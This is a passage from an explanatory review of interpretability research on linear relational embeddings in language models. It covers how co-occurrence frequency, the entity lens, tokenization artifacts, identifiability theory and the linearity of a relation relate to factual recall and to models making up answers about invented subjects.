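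They preferred the causality score to faithfulness because a model early in training often gives the same answer for nearly every subject, which makes a map look faithful. Across relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency.

Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference. A relation that passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of training, was already very likely to have a good map. The smallest model required the most repetition, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

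Models also know frequent facts best, and causality had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy in OLMo-7B. However, OLMo-7B named the constellation of 84% of stars when given five examples, although the causality score was only 44%. These stars and constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average, so the model had learned rare facts that a single map of this kind does not fully capture. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity, because testing this would require training new models on altered text.

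Frequency predicts less in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between faithfulness and co-occurrence, and 0.57 between faithfulness and the frequency of the object alone. The two results are not directly comparable, because they used faithfulness instead of causality and counted whole documents. Their test on capitals fits the frequency explanation. The LRE gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries from the original data set, but for only five of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text.

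### Estimating frequency from the maps

If frequency and linearity are correlated, the quality of a model's maps should help predict how often terms occur in its training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest to estimate this frequency from the faithfulness and causality of the LREs and the probability of the right answer. They fitted it on one model and tested it on another. The table gives the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

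| Estimate based on | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo-7B | Co-occurrences, GPT-J | Co-occurrences, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE scores and probabilities | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Probabilities and accuracy only | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| Average count | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The LRE scores clearly help to estimate how often an object occurs in GPT-J's training text. For co-occurrences in OLMo-7B's training text, estimates that use the scores are barely better than guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when based on Prince William's mother and 131 when based on Prince Harry's.

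### Answers that the subject already suggests

Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict how faithful an LRE will be without using the relation at all. They put a subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and calculated which words its hidden state makes the model ready to produce. If $J_i$ is the model's Jacobian for this prompt at another subject $s_i$ of the same type, their entity lens is

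$$E(s)=\text{average over } i\text{ of }J_i(s-s_i).$$

Subtracting $s_i$ removes what subjects of that type have in common, so for Russia, the lens should promote "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". The lens omits the fixed vector of an LRE because it is meant to show only what the particular subject contributes.

They then asked the model the real question, for instance about the capital, and checked where the lens had ranked its answer. The median rank was about 7th for capitals, about 5,000th for fathers and about 30,000th for CEOs. Over 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, these ranks predicted faithfulness with a rank correlation of 0.74. Controlling for the number of subjects per answer raised the correlation slightly, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject, such as people.

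The table gives the correlation for all seven models tested. The middle column is for a version of the lens that applies the Jacobians to $s$ without subtracting $s_i$, and the last column is for the logit lens.

| Model | Entity lens | Without subtraction | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
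| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

OLMo-3-7B, the main model in the study, gives the strongest result for the entity lens, but in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B the much simpler logit lens predicts faithfulness better. The results also depend on the prompt. Adding a line break before the original prompt raised the correlation for Qwen3 8B from 0.34 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues added the line break for four of the seven models to avoid unusually large hidden states at the first position.

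An LRE and the entity lens are both averages of Jacobians, so they could fail together because slopes at a few subjects describe the model badly. The logit lens uses no slopes, and its good results in Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B make this less likely to be the only reason. Rohweder and colleagues also had the model continue two neutral prompts about each subject and recorded how often the true object appeared. The country appeared for 96% of cities, but the father appeared for only 11% of people. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the object in its top five.

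With subtraction, the correct answer ranks much lower when the other subjects share it. For French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the lens used eight people who spoke other languages and 665 when it used eight other French speakers. Without subtraction, the choice of people hardly mattered.

The earlier swapping test showed that an LRE's fixed vector carries much of the information about the relation. Rohweder and colleagues also replaced the matrix term with the entity lens without subtraction, which contains no information about the relation. This version named the right sport for 21 of 24 athletes, compared with 22 for the complete LRE, and the right playing position for 18, compared with 19. It did worse on cities, correctly naming 7 capitals and 4 largest cities, while the LRE got 12 of each. An athlete's vector therefore already points to the sport, and the fixed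 vector only has to make it the output. However, the results for position were unstable, ranging from 7 to 20 correct when the researchers estimated the fixed vector from other athletes.

### Very few answers, or one for each subject

The entity lens predicts faithfulness badly when a relation has very few possible answers. People are not chiefly known for the gender of their name, but the map for that relation can still do well because it only has to choose between two words. Similarly, the map from landmarks to continents was 92% faithful, although the lens ranked the typical answer only about 270th. Merullo and colleagues left this relation out of their study because Antarctica is the answer in 74% of cases. A map can therefore do well on it by favouring that one word.

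For fathers, mothers and CEOs, where nearly every subject has its own answer, faithfulness was 26 to 38 percentage points lower than the lens predicted. Because there are hundreds of possible names, a small error in the map's output can put the wrong one first.

### Shared first tokens and mistaken names

Some of the variation in faithfulness comes from the data. An answer counts as correct if its first token matches, and 29 of the 69 universities in the data begin with "University". OLMo-3-7B gave this token for 54 of the 91 people whose university it was asked to name. A map that always produced "University" would therefore match the model 59% of the time, which is the faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues report for this relation. Among the mothers' names, 61% share their first token with another.

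Years caused a worse error. OLMo's tokenizer separates the space before a number from its digits, so the map and the model both produced a space and agreed every time. After correction, faithfulness fell from 1.00 to 0.74 for presidents' birth years and to 0.79 for their election years. Using the uncorrected scores for these two relations would have lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

The model may also associate a name with the wrong person or thing. For Rolf Thommessen, listed as an actor in the data, the lens's top token was the beginning of "whistleblower", probably because a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens produced words such as "Jewish" and "Israel", which suit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For a star called rho01 Cnc, it produced "machining", because CNC also refers to computerised machine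 tools. Wrong answers caused by such confusions are weak evidence about whether the relation is linear.

These faults may be why the lens predicts single facts much less well than whole relations. Within a relation, the median correlation between the lens's rank for an answer and the LRE's rank for it was only 0.24, and the correlation was negative for universities and occupations.

### A subject's vector as a sum of its attributes

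If a subject's vector already contains its answers, a relation only has to select one of them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* shows how this can work in a small model. As an illustration with invented codes, suppose *trumpet* is (1,0) and *Alton*, the town in Illinois where Miles Davis was born, is (1,1). We can store both in one vector for Davis,

$$(1,0\,|\,1,1)=(1,0\,|\,0,0)+(0,0\,|\,1,1),$$

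with the first block for his instrument and the second for his birthplace. When the question is about the instrument, a network can subtract 10 from both numbers in the second block and then replace all negative numbers with zero. That leaves (1,0 | 0,0), the code for *trumpet*. A question about his birthplace blanks the first block instead.

The network as a whole is nonlinear because it has to respond to the question. For any one relation, however, it only keeps one block and deletes the other, which a matrix can do. This would explain why a single matrix can replace so much computation.

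The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can store $R$ relations for $N$ subjects this way with vectors of only

$$6R\log N+1$$

dimensions. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a handful of dimensions per relation. The network that selects the answers is equally small, with a width that also grows like $R\log N$. The facts still take up space, because every subject needs its own vector, but they are in the table of embeddings and not in the network's weights.

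The proof shows that such a solution exists, and experiments on invented facts show that training finds something like it. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the network needed only 128 dimensions to memorise every fact when the embeddings were trained, but 512 when they were random and fixed. The researchers also froze a trained network, invented new facts, and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded those facts. The network recalled many of them without further training, so it had learned a general way to select answers.

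In this construction, every relation is linear, so the theory does not by itself explain why the CEO relation is harder to fit than the capital relation. It does predict that when the vectors are too short, the blocks must overlap and the network will confuse a subject's attributes with one another. In models that were too small, 78 to 84% of errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. A real model might store prominent attributes clearly and others faintly, which is close to what Rohweder and colleagues propose.

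The evidence from real language models is weaker. The affine maps that the same researchers fitted to pretrained models worked best about 50 to 80% of the way through the layers. For facts about people, the maps' mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 in those layers and 0.44 at the starting embeddings. Much of the information is therefore added as the layers process the name, whereas in the small model it is in the embedding from the start. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, the maps ranked the right token first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. These results show that the attributes can be read from the representations, but nobody has yet shown that the later layers of these models select among them as the small network does.

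### Models with the same predictions

A map's success could also depend on how a particular model happens to arrange its vectors. Two models can have identical next-token probabilities after every text and still have different hidden states. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out which linear properties such models must share.

A language model scores a token $y$ after a text $x$ by the dot product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final hidden state and $g(y)$ is the output layer's vector for the token. Suppose we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix $M$ and every output vector by the transpose of $M^{-1}$. All the scores stay the same. Now let $sq$ be a text $s$ followed by a question $q$, and suppose the relation was affine in the old model, so that $f(sq)=Af(s)+a$. In the new model, with $\tilde f=Mf$,

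$$\tilde f(sq)=MAM^{-1}\tilde f(s)+Ma,$$

which is also affine.

Models with the same predictions can also have hidden states that differ nonlinearly. If the third coordinate of every output vector is zero, the third coordinate of the hidden state never affects a score. That coordinate could always be zero in one model and the square of the first coordinate in another. An affine map that had to reproduce it might then work in the first model and fail in the second.

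The theorem excludes such cases with two conditions. The map must depend only on the parts of the hidden state that affect the model's predictions, and we must judge its output only on parts that affect them. Under these conditions, a relation is linear either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Both conditions hold if the hidden states and the differences between output vectors each span the whole space.

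For parallel offsets, Marconato and colleagues prove less. Two offsets that are parallel in one model need to be parallel in another only within the part of the space that affects predictions. There, the offsets from *easy* to *easiest* and from *lucky* to *luckiest* are parallel exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\textit{easy}\mid x)}{p(\textit{easiest}\mid x)}=\beta\,\log\frac{p(\textit{lucky}\mid x)}{p(\textit{luckiest}\mid x)}$$

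for every text $x$ and some fixed number $\beta$ other than zero. This resembles the matching ratios that explain parallelograms in word2vec. Yet researchers often see parallel offsets in plots of the full vectors, which the theorem does not guarantee. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training method or the architecture may favour some of the equivalent models over others.

Under the theorem's conditions, the difference between capitals and CEOs must come from what the model predicts, and therefore from what it learned. Frequency and salience could both contribute. But the theorem does not establish which relations will be linear, or why any are. It also requires models to have identical probabilities and the same vocabulary of tokens, while real models trained on the same text agree only approximately. Finally, it concerns final hidden states, but an LRE starts from a middle layer,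 which a model's predictions constrain much less.

### Made-up answers about invented subjects

An affine map gives an output for any subject vector, even a made-up musician's. Lu and colleagues therefore suspected that models hallucinate answers more readily when a relation is linear. Without such a map, a model may be more likely to respond that it doesn't know.

To test this, they wrote questions for 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each, such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" and "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 questions. The right response was therefore to decline, and any definite answer counted as a hallucination. Another language model sorted the responses, and its labels agreed with a human check on all 200 sampled responses.

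Lu and colleagues measured how linear a relation is by how much a fitted map improved direction. All four models made up more answers about the more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The lowest was for Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, while a 24-billion-parameter model from the same company had a correlation of 0.90. How often a model declines to answer also depends heavily on its later training. Llama 3.1 8B declined 34% of the questions before instruction tuning and 80% after it.

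Linearity also predicted the share of the models' wrong answers about real subjects that were still real entities of the right type, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. One model wrongly named Nike, a real company, as the developer of a camera part. Another answer gave the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as Salomon Menuhin, but no publicly known person has that name. This measure favours relations with few possible answers, though, because it is much easier to invent a plausible person than a plausible country.

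The same problem affects the main result. Each correlation rests on 15 relations, which differ in much more than linearity. For example, a model has few continents to guess from but many possible CEOs, and a short list of answers also makes it easier for a map to look faithful. Lu and colleagues found that the association held after controlling for question length and for how real the invented names looked. Their controls for the range of answers only partly separate that range from linearity, and they could not measure how often each relation occurs in the training text.

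Linearity might help models acquire knowledge rather than result from it. When the models did answer questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on linear relations, and Lu and colleagues speculate that such relations are easier to learn from few examples. The frequency thresholds suggest the opposite order, and correlations between relations are not enough to determine which is right.

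They also fitted their maps to real subjects and never applied them to the invented ones, so nothing shows that the models used these maps to make up answers. Testing this would take an intervention, such as taking an invented subject's hidden state, removing the directions that the relation's map uses, and checking whether the model declines to answer more often.
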